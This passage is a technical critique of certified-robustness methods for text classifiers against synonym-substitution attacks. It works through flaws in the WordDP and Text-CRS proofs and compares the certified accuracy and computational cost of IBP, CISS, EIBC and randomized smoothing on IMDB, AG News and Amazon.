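One can't add Laplace noise to a word. WordDP instead uses the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private way to pick one item from a list. Each item r has a utility u(D, r), a number that says how good an answer it is for database D. The sensitivity s is the most that changing one record can change the utility of any item. The mechanism picks r with probability proportional to

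exp( ε · u(D, r) / (2s) )

Suppose a hospital has ten patients with flu and eight with measles, and wants to report the more common illness. The utility of an illness is its number of patients, and s is 1. For ε = 1 the weights are e⁵ and e⁴, so the mechanism returns flu with probability 0.73 and measles with probability 0.27. If one record changes from flu to measles, the counts are nine and nine, and both probabilities become 0.5. The probability of measles grows by a factor of 1.86, within the limit of 2.72.

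In the general proof, changing one record changes each weight by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). A probability is one weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and the sum also changes by at most a factor of e^(ε/2), so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The proof requires the list of items to stay the same. If changing a record removed measles from the list, its probability would drop from 0.27 to 0, and no value of ε allows for that.

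The list in WordDP consists of every text within L swaps of X. Call these texts the candidates. The utility of a candidate Z is

u = exp( −‖f(Z) − f(X)‖₁ )

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. A candidate with the same scores as X has a utility of 1, and the utility falls as the scores diverge. The mechanism therefore prefers candidates that f scores much as it scores X.

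Wang and colleagues take the distance to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the sensitivity 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. But for score vectors that add up to 1, the distance can reach 2, as it does for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ by 1 in each position. The sensitivity is then 1 − 1/e², or 0.865, so a defender who sets ε = 1 gets a guarantee for ε = 1.37. Halving the distance fixes this, and the calculations below assume that fix.

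### Uniform draws with weights

To run the mechanism exactly, a defender would have to run f on every candidate, because the probabilities depend on f's scores. A text with 100 replaceable words and three alternatives for each has about 18.6 billion candidates within five swaps.

WordDP therefore draws n candidates uniformly and multiplies each one's scores by its weight, exp(εu/(2s)). This takes n + 1 runs of f, one for each draw and one for X. The method is valid as an approximation because, for large n, the weighted averages are proportional to the exact mechanism's scores, with the same constant for every label. The highest-scoring label and the ratios between labels' scores are therefore the same.

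The weights don't make much difference. Utilities run from 1/e to 1, a range exactly as wide as the sensitivity, so the largest possible weight is e^(ε/2) times the smallest. In this table for two labels, the last column gives the share of candidates that must agree with X in an unweighted vote, if f is fully confident about every candidate:

| ε | Required ratio | Required weighted score | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Required unweighted share |
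|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.550 | 1.05 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 1.28 | 0.679 |
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 1.65 | 0.818 |
| 1.5 | 20.09 | 0.953 | 2.12 | 0.905 |

WordDP is therefore close to a uniform average over all texts within L swaps. As ε approaches 0, the weights become equal and the required ratio approaches 1, so any lead is enough to certify the prediction.

The weights have little effect, but that effect can be harmful. They favour candidates that agree with the text as received, so if an attacker has already fooled f on that text, they favour the wrong label. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), a dissertation by the lead author of the WordDP paper, describes a variant without certificates that reverses the preference, with ε set to 10. Candidates that disagree with the received text can then have up to e⁵,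 or 148, times the weight of those that agree. That helps against successful attacks, but it seems drastic for ordinary texts. If 99% of a text's candidates fully agreed with it and 1% fully disagreed, the 1% would outweigh the rest.

### A false certificate

Wang and colleagues' derivation of the e^(2ε) condition, in the paper's appendix, is sound apart from some misprints. It closely follows Lecuyer and colleagues' proof and assumes the model is already ε-differentially private. The problem is the earlier claim that the exponential mechanism makes f differentially private, because the candidates are rewordings of the input text, and an attacker who changes the text also changes the list of candidates.

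A two-word text is enough to show the consequence. Suppose a and a′ are synonyms of each other, b and b′ are synonyms of each other, and the attacker may make one swap, so L = 1. The classifier f reads only the first word. It labels a text positive with full confidence if the word is a, and negative with full confidence if it is a′. For ε = 0.1, the result is

| Text received | Candidates that agree with it | Candidate that disagrees | WordDP's label | Ratio of scores |
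|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b | a b, a b′ | a′ b | positive | 2.10 |
| a′ b | a′ b, a′ b′ | a b | negative | 2.10 |

In each row, two candidates agree with the received text and each has 1.05 times the weight of the third, so the ratio is 2.10. The condition requires only 1.22, so "a b" gets a certificate that no single swap can change its positive label. But replacing a with a′ does change it. The text "a′ b" also gets a certificate for the opposite label, even though each certificate covers the other text.

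Differential privacy fails for the candidate "a b′". The mechanism picks it about 34% of the time when the text is "a b". After the attack changes the text to "a′ b", the candidate is two swaps away, so its probability drops to 0.

The list usually changes much more for long texts. In the text with 100 replaceable words, nearly all candidates within five swaps use all five. If the attacker changes one word, a candidate whose five swaps were on other words is six swaps away from the new text and drops off the list. A single swap removes about 93% of the candidates this way. The candidates that replace them are similar texts, and f may well label them the same way, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

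Lecuyer and colleagues' framework does have room for items that disappear. They use a looser form of differential privacy in which a probability may also change by a fixed amount γ (usually written δ) on top of the factor e^ε. Their condition is then

F(X, c) > e^(2ε) · F(X, i) + (1 + e^ε) · γ

Setting ε = 0 turns this into F(X, c) > F(X, i) + 2γ. If f's scores are all 0 or 1, this is the test of Ye and colleagues, with γ equal to q_X, the largest share of copies that the attacker can replace. Their method can thus be read as differential privacy with all the allowance in γ. WordDP puts it all in ε instead, which leaves nothing to cover lost candidates.

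Including the missing allowance removes the false certificate. An unweighted vote on "a b" splits two to one, and the attacker can replace one candidate in three, so certification would require 0.67 to exceed 0.33 + 2 × 0.33 = 0.99, which it does not. For the longer text, γ would be 0.93 after a single swap, far above the limit of one half.

Nobody seems to have pointed out the mistake in print. Wang's dissertation repeats the proof with the same candidate set and sensitivity, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) restates the guarantee without examining the derivation.

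### Two ways to make the theorem true

The theorem holds if the same list is used for both the original and the attacked text. In the example, the list would stay at "a b", "a b′" and "a′ b" even after the attacker sent "a′ b", and the positive label would win by 2 to 1.05, as certified. The paper's proof probably assumes this, since it uses the same set of candidates for both texts. But a deployed system receives only "a′ b". It would need the original text to use the right list, and if it had the original, it could classify that directly.

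The other way is to set L to the length of the text and use closed synonym classes, where all synonyms of a word have the same synonyms. Every rewording of a text then has the same candidates, so the system can find them without the original text. In the two-word example with L = 2, both texts have all four combinations as candidates. The leading label is ahead only by the weight factor of 1.05, which is less than 1.22, so WordDP correctly issues no certificate. The same holds at any ε, since e^(ε/2) is always smaller than e^(2ε).

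Wang and colleagues assume closed classes. Lists built with a similarity cut-off aren't closed, because a synonym of a word's synonym may be too different from the original word to be on its list. A defender would therefore have to merge each chain of synonyms into one class and accept the loss of information described earlier. The paper doesn't require L to equal the text length, and most of its experiments use a smaller L.

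With closed synonym classes and no limit on the number of swaps, the exponential mechanism adds nothing useful to the proof. Every overlap in Ye and colleagues' method is then 1, so any lead in an unweighted vote is enough for a certificate, apart from sampling error. The exponential mechanism's weights make the result depend on which rewording the classifier receives, and the defender then needs the factor e^(2ε) to compensate for that dependence.

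### The normalising constant and the sampling error

Even with a fixed list, two more steps in the proof need repair. To connect the exact mechanism with the weighted draws, Wang and colleagues use the same normalising constant, the sum of all the weights, for X and X′. But the weights depend on f's scores for the received text, so the sums generally differ.

That slip is harmless because the classifier compares labels within one text, and every label in that comparison has the same constant. Leaving the constant out also improves the result. Each weight changes by at most a factor of e^(ε/2) between X and X′, so the leading label's total can fall, and the rival's can rise, by at most that factor. The leading total therefore needs to be only e^ε times the rival's, instead of e^(2ε) times. For ε = 1 and two labels, this lowers the required score from 0.88 to 0.73.

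The treatment of sampling error is a more serious problem. Like Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, and allow an error of

√( ln(2C / (1 − η)) / (2n) )

in either direction, where C is the number of labels and η is the confidence level. This is correct for an average of n numbers between 0 and 1. But their formula for the final score adds up the n weighted scores and doesn't divide by n. If one does divide, the terms can still be as large as 2.2 for ε = 1, because that is the largest weight, and the interval is too narrow by the same factor. Dividing all the weights by the largest one would fix this.

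The supplementary results suggest that the experiments also omitted the division, or else omitted the confidence interval. For IMDB with L = 9 and ε = 1, Wang and colleagues report certificates for 55.1% of texts with only ten draws. With ten draws and two labels, the error at 95% confidence is 0.47. The rival label's upper limit is then at least 0.47, and the winning label's lower limit would have to exceed 7.39 times that, or 3.46. An average of terms no larger than 2.2 can't reach 3.46, so no texts should have been certified. The share should then have risen with more draws, but with 1,000 it was 54.9%. If the program used undivided sums, the allowance for error would have been too small to matter.

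With the weights scaled so that the largest is 1, even a unanimous and fully confident vote would need 155 draws to pass at this ε and confidence level.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP with an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. Before any attack, it correctly labelled 88.4% of IMDB reviews and 91.8% of items in AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They generated 2,000 attacked texts with PWWS and tried candidate sets with L between 5 and 40. The average IMDB review in their data had 270 words and the average news item had 45, so 40 swaps cover most of a news item but only a small part of a review. If the synonym classes were closed, the news certificates for L = 40 would be the most likely to be valid.

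Raising ε lowered certified accuracy, which fell to almost zero on IMDB near ε = 1.5. This agrees with the table above, where the winning label needs about 95% of the total score at that setting. A larger L mostly raised certified accuracy on AG News but lowered it in another experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to greater randomness and the fall to a stricter condition, although that condition doesn't contain L. A larger L could raise certified accuracy, because changing L also changes the candidates and therefore the smoothed classifier. But if it did and the certificates were valid, a defender would have no reason to choose a small L, because a certificate against 40 swaps also covers five.

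For the accuracy on attacked texts, Wang and colleagues compare WordDP with three other methods:

| Method | IMDB | AG News | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.172 | 0.194 | all attacked texts |
| IBP | 0.722 | 0.823 | all attacked texts |
| DNE | 0.823 | 0.909 | all attacked texts |
| Ye and colleagues' method, rerun | 0.727 | 0.647 | unclear |
| WordDP | 0.972 | 0.719 | only texts whose originals had a certificate |

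WordDP's figures are conditional accuracies, the paper's term for the share of certified clean texts whose attacked version still gets the correct label. They come from the best setting on each dataset. The figures for IBP and DNE are conventional accuracies that Wang and colleagues took from other publications. They ran Ye and colleagues' method themselves, they say, to compare certified and conditional accuracy, but they describe the other methods' figures in this table as conventional accuracy.

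Leaving out the uncertified texts can make the reported accuracy much higher. Suppose half of the reviews had certificates, and under attack WordDP labelled 97.2% of those and half of the others correctly. Its accuracy over all reviews would be 73.6%, about the same as IBP's and well below DNE's. The share with certificates at the best setting may be smaller than half, because on both datasets the settings with a higher ε had higher conditional accuracy but fewer certificates.

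WordDP's best conditional accuracy on AG News was 71.9%, which is hard to reconcile with valid certificates. Wang and colleagues report that WordDP labelled close to 100% of the clean texts correctly, and that they tested only attacks within the limit of L swaps. If valid certificates covered these attacks, conditional accuracy should also be close to 100% at every ε. There should also be no trade-off between the number of certificates and their reliability, but the paper presents one as a result.

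Either a false theorem or a mismatch between the word lists would explain this. PWWS takes replacements from WordNet and also swaps names, while Wang and colleagues suggest building the synonym sets from GloVe. An attack that used words outside those sets would not contradict any certificate. Ye and colleagues' method also scores low on the same dataset, and their theorem is sound, so if that score is also a conditional accuracy, it supports the mismatch explanation. Restricting the attack to the listed swaps and checking whether any certified text changes label would distinguish between the two explanations.

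The near-perfect accuracy on clean texts is odd, because the LSTM on its own mislabels 8% to 12% of them and averaging over reworded copies seldom improves accuracy by that much. Perhaps the test set contained only texts that the LSTM had labelled correctly before the attack, which would make the comparison with IBP and DNE even more uneven. A table in the supplement also gives a "certified accuracy" of 83.6% where only 55.1% of texts have certificates, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The column probably shows accuracy among the certified texts.

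Wang's dissertation adds results for BERT without any training on reworded texts. WordDP still issued certificates in this setting, while Ye and colleagues' method had a certified accuracy near zero. Lecuyer and colleagues had seen the same collapse with images when they left the noise out of training. These results don't conflict with Ye and colleagues' own BERT results, because they had trained the top layer on reworded texts. The comparison also does little to support WordDP, since at a low ε its test requires little more than a majority and makes no deduction for the copies that an attacker can replace.

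## Does it help to draw closer synonyms more often?

Ye and colleagues reword a text by drawing each word at random from a synonym list, where the hundredth word is as likely to be drawn as the original. In Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues object that this treats near and distant synonyms alike. Their example is "good", whose list includes both "excellent" and "admirable". In GloVe, "excellent" has a cosine similarity of 0.788 to "good", compared with 0.223 for "admirable", so they want to draw "excellent" more often.

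Favouring close synonyms keeps the copies nearer to the text, so the base classifier f should label more of them correctly. This is a better argument than the claim that equal probabilities are unrealistic, because a certificate has to hold against the worst permitted rewording, however unlikely. The published proof, however, has a gap much like the one in WordDP's proof.

### The staircase distribution

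Text-CRS takes its probabilities from the staircase mechanism, a differential privacy method that adds noise to numbers. The noise's density looks like stairs descending on both sides of zero, with each step lower than the previous one by a factor of e^(−ε). *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012) proves, under a mild technical condition, that noise of this shape keeps numerical answers as accurate as possible at a given level of privacy.

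Zhang and colleagues rank a word's synonyms by cosine similarity. The word itself has rank 0, its closest synonym has rank 1, and so on. The probability of drawing the word with rank a is proportional to e^(−aε). They set ε = 5/s, where s is the length of the list, and test lists of 50, 100 and 250 words.

For a list of 100 words, ε is 0.05, so a word keeps its original form in 4.9% of copies instead of 1%. Half of all draws come from the first 14 words, and the last word appears about 1/141 as often as the original. These proportions barely depend on the length of the list, because ε shrinks as the list grows.

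The optimality proof matters little here because it concerns the accuracy of numbers. Even for that purpose, *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* finds that ordinary Laplace noise does about as well when ε is small. When each step holds one word, as in Text-CRS, Laplace noise rounded towards zero would give exactly the same probabilities as staircase noise.

### A radius counted in steps

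The certificate limits how far the whole text may move. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs one step, replacing another with its fourth-closest costs four, and the costs add up over the text. If the winning label has a vote share of p_A and the runner-up p_B, the theorem states that no rewording can change the label if its total cost is at most

RAD = max{ (1/2ε) · log(p_A / p_B), −(1/ε) · log(1 − p_A + p_B) }

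with natural logarithms.

Both expressions assume that a rewording of d steps changes the probability of any copy by at most a factor of e^(εd). The first comes from replacing ε with εd in WordDP's condition and solving for d, so certifying a prediction against a larger attack now requires a larger lead.

The other expression comes from bounding the share of votes the winner did not get. This share, 1 − p_A, can grow to at most e^(εd) · (1 − p_A), so the winner has at least 1 − e^(εd) · (1 − p_A). Setting this equal to e^(εd) · p_B, the most the runner-up can have, and solving for d gives the expression.

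Take lists of 100 words and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05. The two expressions give 10 · log 19 = 29.4 and −20 · log 0.1 = 46.1, so the radius is about 46 steps. That is enough for 46 swaps to the closest synonym, or for 11 swaps to the fourth-closest, which cost 44. With two labels, the expression based on the lost votes is never the smaller one, and it gives these radii:

| Winner's vote share | List of 50 | List of 100 | List of 250 |
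|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.80 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 45.8 |
| 0.95 | 23.0 | 46.1 | 115.1 |
| 0.99 | 39.1 | 78.2 | 195.6 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 sampled copies | 88.9 | 177.7 | 444.4 |

A longer list gives a larger radius for the same vote share but, like a larger K, tends to lower the vote share. The last row uses the sample size and the 0.1% error rate from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With these settings, no certificate is possible on lists of 100 against two swaps to the last word, which total 198 steps.

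Zhang and colleagues give the example of a radius of 200 in a 50-word text, which would let the attacker replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. Of the three list lengths, only 250 can reach that radius, and it requires a vote share of about 0.991. In an IMDB review of average length, a radius of 200 allows less than one step per word.

Text-CRS also has certificates for inserted and deleted words, but their unit makes a serious weakness hard to see. These certificates limit the total number of places the words move. Deleting the first word of a 50-word text moves the other 49 words up one place each and sends the empty slot to the end, for a total of 98 places, but the largest possible radius is 50. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) concludes that in texts of more than two words, these certificates can't guarantee protection against even one arbitrary insertion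 or deletion.

### Whose list does the attacked text use?

The factor e^(εd) is correct if a swap only shifts the noise along one fixed list. *TSS* (2020), which certifies image classifiers against changes such as blurring and rotation, calls this condition additivity, which means that applying a transformation with strength α and then β has the same effect as applying it once with strength α + β. Blurring meets this condition, but rotation does not because each turn interpolates between pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30. For rotation, *TSS* therefore uses a longer proof that tests many sampled angles and bounds the pixel changes between them.

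Staircase noise also works on numbers. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) adds it to positions on a single ordered grid. Moving up three places from position 7 gives position 10, whatever the value was before someone changed it to 7. If the noise would move a value past the end of the grid, the value stops at the last position. This does no harm because the same rule applies to every starting value.

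Each word, however, has its own ranked list. For words, additivity would require the closest synonym of a word's closest synonym to be the word's second-closest synonym. The angles from the earlier chain of adjectives give these lists for its first three words:

| Word | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superb | great | good |
| great | great | good | superb |
| good | good | great | superb |

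In the proof in their Appendix A, Zhang and colleagues count replacing "superb" with "great" as one step, and they represent the attacked text by moving the centre of the noise one step along the list for "superb". But a deployed system receives only "great" and draws from the list for "great", which the proof does not cover. "Superb" has rank 2 on that list, so the swap multiplies its probability by e^(−2ε), even though the proof counts the swap as one step.

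The certificate can be false if the lists also differ in which words they contain. Suppose each list has only two words, ε is 0.1, and a review reads "superb cast, superb script". The classifier f labels a review "lukewarm" if it contains "good" and "enthusiastic" otherwise. The list for "superb" holds "superb" and "great", so f labels every copy "enthusiastic", and a sample of 100,000 gives a radius of 88 steps. The attacker changes the review to "great cast, great script", which takes two steps. The list for "great" holds "great" and "good", with probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. Only 0.525², or 28%, of the new copies avoid "good", so the smoothed classifier labels the new review "lukewarm".

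A brief remark in the proof excludes copies that the original text can't produce. Ye and colleagues make a deduction for these copies through q_X.

Such copies should be rarer with longer lists, because the words missing from the other list are mostly distant ones. Suppose the last ten of 100 words on the list for "great" are missing from the list for "superb". Staircase sampling draws one of them 0.44% of the time, compared with 10% for uniform sampling. But if the attacker makes 100 such swaps in a long review, 36% of the copies contain at least one word that the original could not have produced in that position.

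The number of steps also depends on the direction of the swap. Replacing "superb" with "great" takes one step, but the reverse takes two. If an attacker replaces "superb" with "great", a certificate with a radius of one step for the received text therefore doesn't cover the original, even though the attacker needed only one step. The earlier argument that a certificate for the received text also protects the original requires symmetric rules, and ranks aren't symmetric.

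### Correcting the cost of a swap

A defender can repair the theorem by defining the size of a swap as the largest difference between any word's ranks on the two lists. When "great" replaces "superb", "superb" moves from rank 0 to rank 2 and no other word moves further, so the swap counts as two steps in either direction. No copy's probability can then change by more than the permitted factor, provided that the lists contain the same words.

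With this correction, drawing closer synonyms more often can help. When every perturbation set contained all six adjectives, every vote under uniform sampling was a tie. With staircase sampling and ε = 5/6, 92% of the copies of "superb film" are positive. The radius is 2.26 steps, enough to cover the swap to "great". Four of the six reviews get valid certificates, the same four as with uniform draws from three words. No certificate for "good film" or "decent film" covers all their permitted swaps, and none should, because the two reviews are one swap apart and have different labels.

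If all the words in a group suggest the same label and fit on one list, uniform sampling is better, because swaps within the group don't affect the vote. Under staircase sampling, each swap shifts the probabilities and uses up part of the radius.

When a group is too large for one list, some words will appear on only one of the two lists, which makes the corrected cost infinite. The defender can still use Ye and colleagues' test after recomputing the overlaps. The overlap of two lists is the sum, over every word on either list, of the smaller of its two probabilities. The lists for "superb" and "great" in the table overlap by 0.967 at ε = 0.05, compared with 1 under uniform sampling. Twenty words with that overlap would raise q_X from 0 to 0.49, nearly enough to rule out a certificate. Certifying the same reviews with both kinds of sampling under this test would show whether the larger majorities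 make up for the lost overlap.

### Using distances instead of ranks

Metric differential privacy also favours nearby words, but it measures distances between word vectors. Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, use this definition: for any words x and x′ and any replacement y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

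where M is the random replacement procedure and d is the Euclidean distance between the vectors of x and x′. Close words must have similar probabilities of becoming y, while distant words may differ more.

One such procedure adds random noise κ, with density proportional to exp(−ε‖κ‖), to a word's vector and returns the word nearest to the result. All the vectors are in the same space, so swapping x for x′ shifts the centre of the noise. Any word in the vocabulary can be chosen as a replacement, so any copy generated from the attacked text could also be generated from the original.

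In crowded parts of the space, however, this noise often leads to irrelevant words being picked, because they are as close there as real synonyms are elsewhere. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that adapts to how densely the words are packed. It first chooses the number of candidates at random, typically about the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 11 for 50,000 words. It then takes that many of the nearest words, including the original, adds a random amount to each distance and picks the word with the smallest total.

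Xu and colleagues used the procedures to make training and test texts, but did not use voting or certificates. They added four reworded copies of each text to the training data, and the resulting classifiers did better than IBP-trained networks on both original and reworded texts. But the test rewordings were random, whereas an attacker would search for damaging ones. The IBP networks had also been trained to withstand a different list of substitutions.

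The argument behind the Text-CRS radius would give a valid certificate here, but the radius, measured in vector distance, would probably be too small to be useful. For vectors with n entries, the noise has an average length of n/ε. With 300 entries, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies certifies a total change of only 8.9/ε, so the average noise on each word must be about 34 times as long as the attacker's total change over the whole text. Noise that strong would probably replace most words with unrelated ones.

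### What the certificates cover

Ye and colleagues' certificate covers every listed synonym in up to R words, however low its rank. A step-based certificate with a radius of 46 steps can't cover even one swap that takes 47, but it can cover replacements below Ye and colleagues' similarity cut-off of 0.8, which their certificate leaves out. If a word has an overlap below one half, Ye and colleagues' method can't certify the text at all, while a step-based certificate with corrected step counts can still cover swaps elsewhere in the text that take few steps.

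Zhang and colleagues report that their method has higher certified accuracy than Ye and colleagues' method in 17 of 18 settings. However, their procedure returns a radius for any majority, even when the radius is too small to cover a single swap, such as 0.4 steps.

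## How many texts have been certified, and at what cost?

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of a sample of IMDB film reviews with BERT as the base classifier. Two other groups later ran the same method with BERT on the same collection. One certified 69.20%, and the other between 75.8% and 86.4%, depending on the size of the perturbation sets. Much of the difference probably comes from the synonym lists and from what each group counted as a certificate.

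### The original results

In Ye and colleagues' tests, the attacker could replace every word at once. These are the certified accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Base classifier | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Huang and colleagues | word-level CNN | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | word-level CNN | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| Random swaps | word-level CNN | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| Random swaps | character-level CNN | 82.03 | not reported |
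| Random swaps | BERT | 87.35 | not reported |

The figures come from random samples of 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews. The standard error of a share p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.1 points for an IMDB figure near 80% and about 0.5 points for the Amazon figures. (One review in 1,250 is worth exactly 0.08 points, and none of the five IMDB figures is a multiple of that. They may be averages over several runs, or the sample may have had a slightly different size.)

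With the same kind of network, random swaps beat the better IBP method on IMDB by 1.42 points. If the two methods were tested on independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be 1.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If they were tested on the same 1,250 reviews, the standard error would be smaller, because it would depend only on the reviews where the methods disagree. The lead of about 18 reviews would then reach twice its standard error only if the methods disagreed on fewer than about 80 reviews. Ye and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements.

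The other leads are much clearer. BERT is 7.61 points ahead of the better IBP network, about five standard errors, and the lead on Amazon is 10.92 points, about 16 standard errors. The BERT lead shows an advantage of a method that works with any classifier, since IBP gives no useful bound for BERT.

However, the IBP networks did very badly on Amazon. The dataset has five labels, so the most common one must cover at least 20% of the reviews. A program that gave every review that label would be immune to synonym swaps, and its certified accuracy would be higher than either IBP network's. Even 24.92% isn't far above 20%. Ye and colleagues trained the IBP networks with the schedules recommended in the original papers, which may not have suited this dataset.

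### The same method with harder synonym lists

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* introduced CISS, which combines IBP with smoothing, and compared it with the earlier methods on Jia and colleagues' synonym lists. The paper describes these lists as more complicated than those of Ye and colleagues. In CISS, a small network turns the text into a vector, and IBP calculates how far any permitted rewording could move that vector. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector many times and takes a vote among BERT's predictions on the noisy versions. It certifies the text if the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem is at least as large as the IBP distance. IBP's bounds have to pass through only the small network, not BERT.

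Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used the same lists but improved IBP itself. Their method, EIBC, trains the word vectors to shrink the boxes that IBP starts from, which tightens the bounds. For each word, it finds the largest distance to any synonym in each coordinate, and training reduces the sum of these distances. If a word has the vector (0, 0) and its synonyms have (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4), the sum is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Reducing this sum alone would also pull together unrelated words that are connected by a chain of synonyms, so training also pushes each word away from randomly chosen non-synonyms until they are a set distance apart.

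These are the certified accuracies on Jia and colleagues' lists, again with no limit on the number of swaps. Yelp is a collection of customer reviews.

| Method | Network | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as run for the CISS comparison | CNN | 68.60 | 83.81 |
| IBP, larger network and new tuning | CNN | 76.73 | 88.72 |
| Random swaps | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 |
| CISS | BERT | 76.45 | 90.58 |
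| EIBC with IBP training | CNN | 84.78 | 93.66 |

Random swaps with BERT certified 18 points fewer IMDB reviews than in the original experiment. The CISS paper attributes this to the chains of synonyms, which put unrelated words into the same perturbation sets. In its experiments, the method had to drop from 96% to 82% accuracy on unaltered text to gain robustness. If those figures are for Yelp, as the 96% suggests, the method certified nearly every review it labelled correctly. In that case, most of the loss came from copies that BERT could no longer classify correctly, and little from the deduction for overlap, as one would expect from lists with such long chains.

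In the two rows for plain IBP, a larger CNN and new tuning raised the IMDB figure by about eight points, far more than the 1.42 points by which random swaps had beaten IBP with a CNN in the original comparison. With better word vectors as well, a small CNN outperformed both methods that used BERT. Its certificates are also deterministic, so they carry no risk of sampling error.

### What did the Text-CRS rerun count?

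Zhang and colleagues compared their staircase sampling with the uniform sampling of Ye and colleagues on 500 texts from each of three datasets, using the same synonym sets for both. In each cell below, the certified accuracy for uniform sampling comes before the one for staircase sampling:

| Dataset and base classifier | Lists of 50 | Lists of 100 | Lists of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 86.4 / 88.8 | 85.2 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 87.0 |
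| AG News, BERT | 92.0 / 92.8 | 89.2 / 92.0 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 82.8 / 82.6 | 80.0 / 82.4 | 80.2 / 83.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2 / 93.6 | 86.4 / 90.2 | 86.2 / 87.6 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8 / 84.0 | 77.6 / 81.6 | 77.0 / 78.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.4 / 89.6 | 82.8 / 83.6 | 75.8 / 78.8 |

Staircase sampling is ahead by 2.8 points on average. With 500 texts, each figure has a standard error of between 1.1 and 1.9 points, and only two of the 18 differences would exceed twice their standard error if the samples were independent. But nearly all the differences favor staircase sampling, and both methods probably ran on the same texts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. Uniform sampling is ahead in one cell, and CISS certified 84.0% of IMDB reviews with lists of 250, against 78.8% for staircase sampling, although Zhang and colleagues write that their method beats both rivals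 in every setting.

The meaning of these percentages is less clear. A staircase certificate covers only rewordings within a certain number of steps, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many steps the certificate had to cover for a text to count. Since their procedure returns a radius for any reliable majority, they probably counted every correct label with a radius above zero, however small.

Their other results fit this reading. Certified accuracy averaged only 2.7 points below the same networks' accuracy on unaltered test texts. In their plots, certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. Requiring a radius large enough to cover a few distant synonyms would therefore have lowered the staircase figures.

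It is also unclear how Zhang and colleagues counted certificates for uniform sampling. In their original experiment on IMDB, certified accuracy rose by 3.84 points when the perturbation sets grew from 50 to 100 words, because larger sets overlap more, but in the rerun it fell in all six rows. This may be because they counted every reliable majority without subtracting q_X. The overlaps could also have been close to 1 already with lists of 50, leaving little to gain from longer ones.

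If they did leave out q_X, both columns measure how often a network reliably classifies most reworded copies of a text correctly. The staircase lead would then confirm that copies with closer synonyms are easier to classify, but not that more texts are safe from an attacker. If they subtracted q_X only for uniform sampling, uniform sampling had to meet a much stricter requirement. Either way, the comparison doesn't show whether the larger majorities make up for the lost overlap.

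The highest figure for IMDB, 89.6%, probably includes certificates against almost no change, and the staircase proof has the gap described earlier, so this isn't the strongest result. For certificates against any number of listed swaps, the highest of these figures are 87.35% on the original lists, with random swaps and BERT, and 84.78% on Jia and colleagues' lists, with EIBC. Nobody appears to have tested EIBC on the original lists, which should be easier for it because they offer fewer options.

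### Why Amazon rose from 25% to 90%

With BERT and lists of 50, the rerun using uniform sampling certified 90.2% of Amazon reviews, compared with 24.92% in the original experiment. Most of this difference probably comes from the labels, since Ye and colleagues used five and Zhang and colleagues used only "positive" and "negative".

Star ratings are hard to certify because votes are often split between neighbouring ratings. Suppose 55% of a review's copies get four stars, 35% get five, 8% get three and 2% get two. The lead is 0.20, so a certificate requires q_X to be below 0.10, even before the sampling correction. If the classifier instead had two labels, positive for four or five stars and negative for the rest, the lead would be 0.80 and the limit on q_X would rise to 0.40. Swapping "good" for "great" might well change a reader's guess about the number of stars too, so some of the reviews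 that miss out on a certificate probably shouldn't have one.

The number of labels matters less than how close they are in meaning. AG News has four labels, but its topics are easier to tell apart than star ratings, and the rerun certified between 83.2% and 92.0% of its texts with uniform sampling. The Amazon experiments also used different networks and may have counted certificates differently. Ye and colleagues don't report their accuracy on unaltered Amazon reviews, so readers can't work out how much of the increase each difference explains.

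### How many times the model has to run

Smoothing needs many runs of the base classifier for each text, while IBP needs about one:

| Method | Runs of the model per text | Allowed chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | about 1, with interval arithmetic | none |
| Ye and colleagues | 5,000 | 1% |
| CISS | 30,050 | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,100 | 0.1% |

The last two numbers include small extra samples, of 50 and 100 copies, used only to pick the leading label. At a thousand runs a second, a certificate would take 5 seconds with 5,000 copies and 100 seconds with 100,100. Certifying all 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set would take about 35 hours in the first case and 29 days in the second. This explains why researchers who use smoothing often test on small samples, which increases the sampling error in their results.

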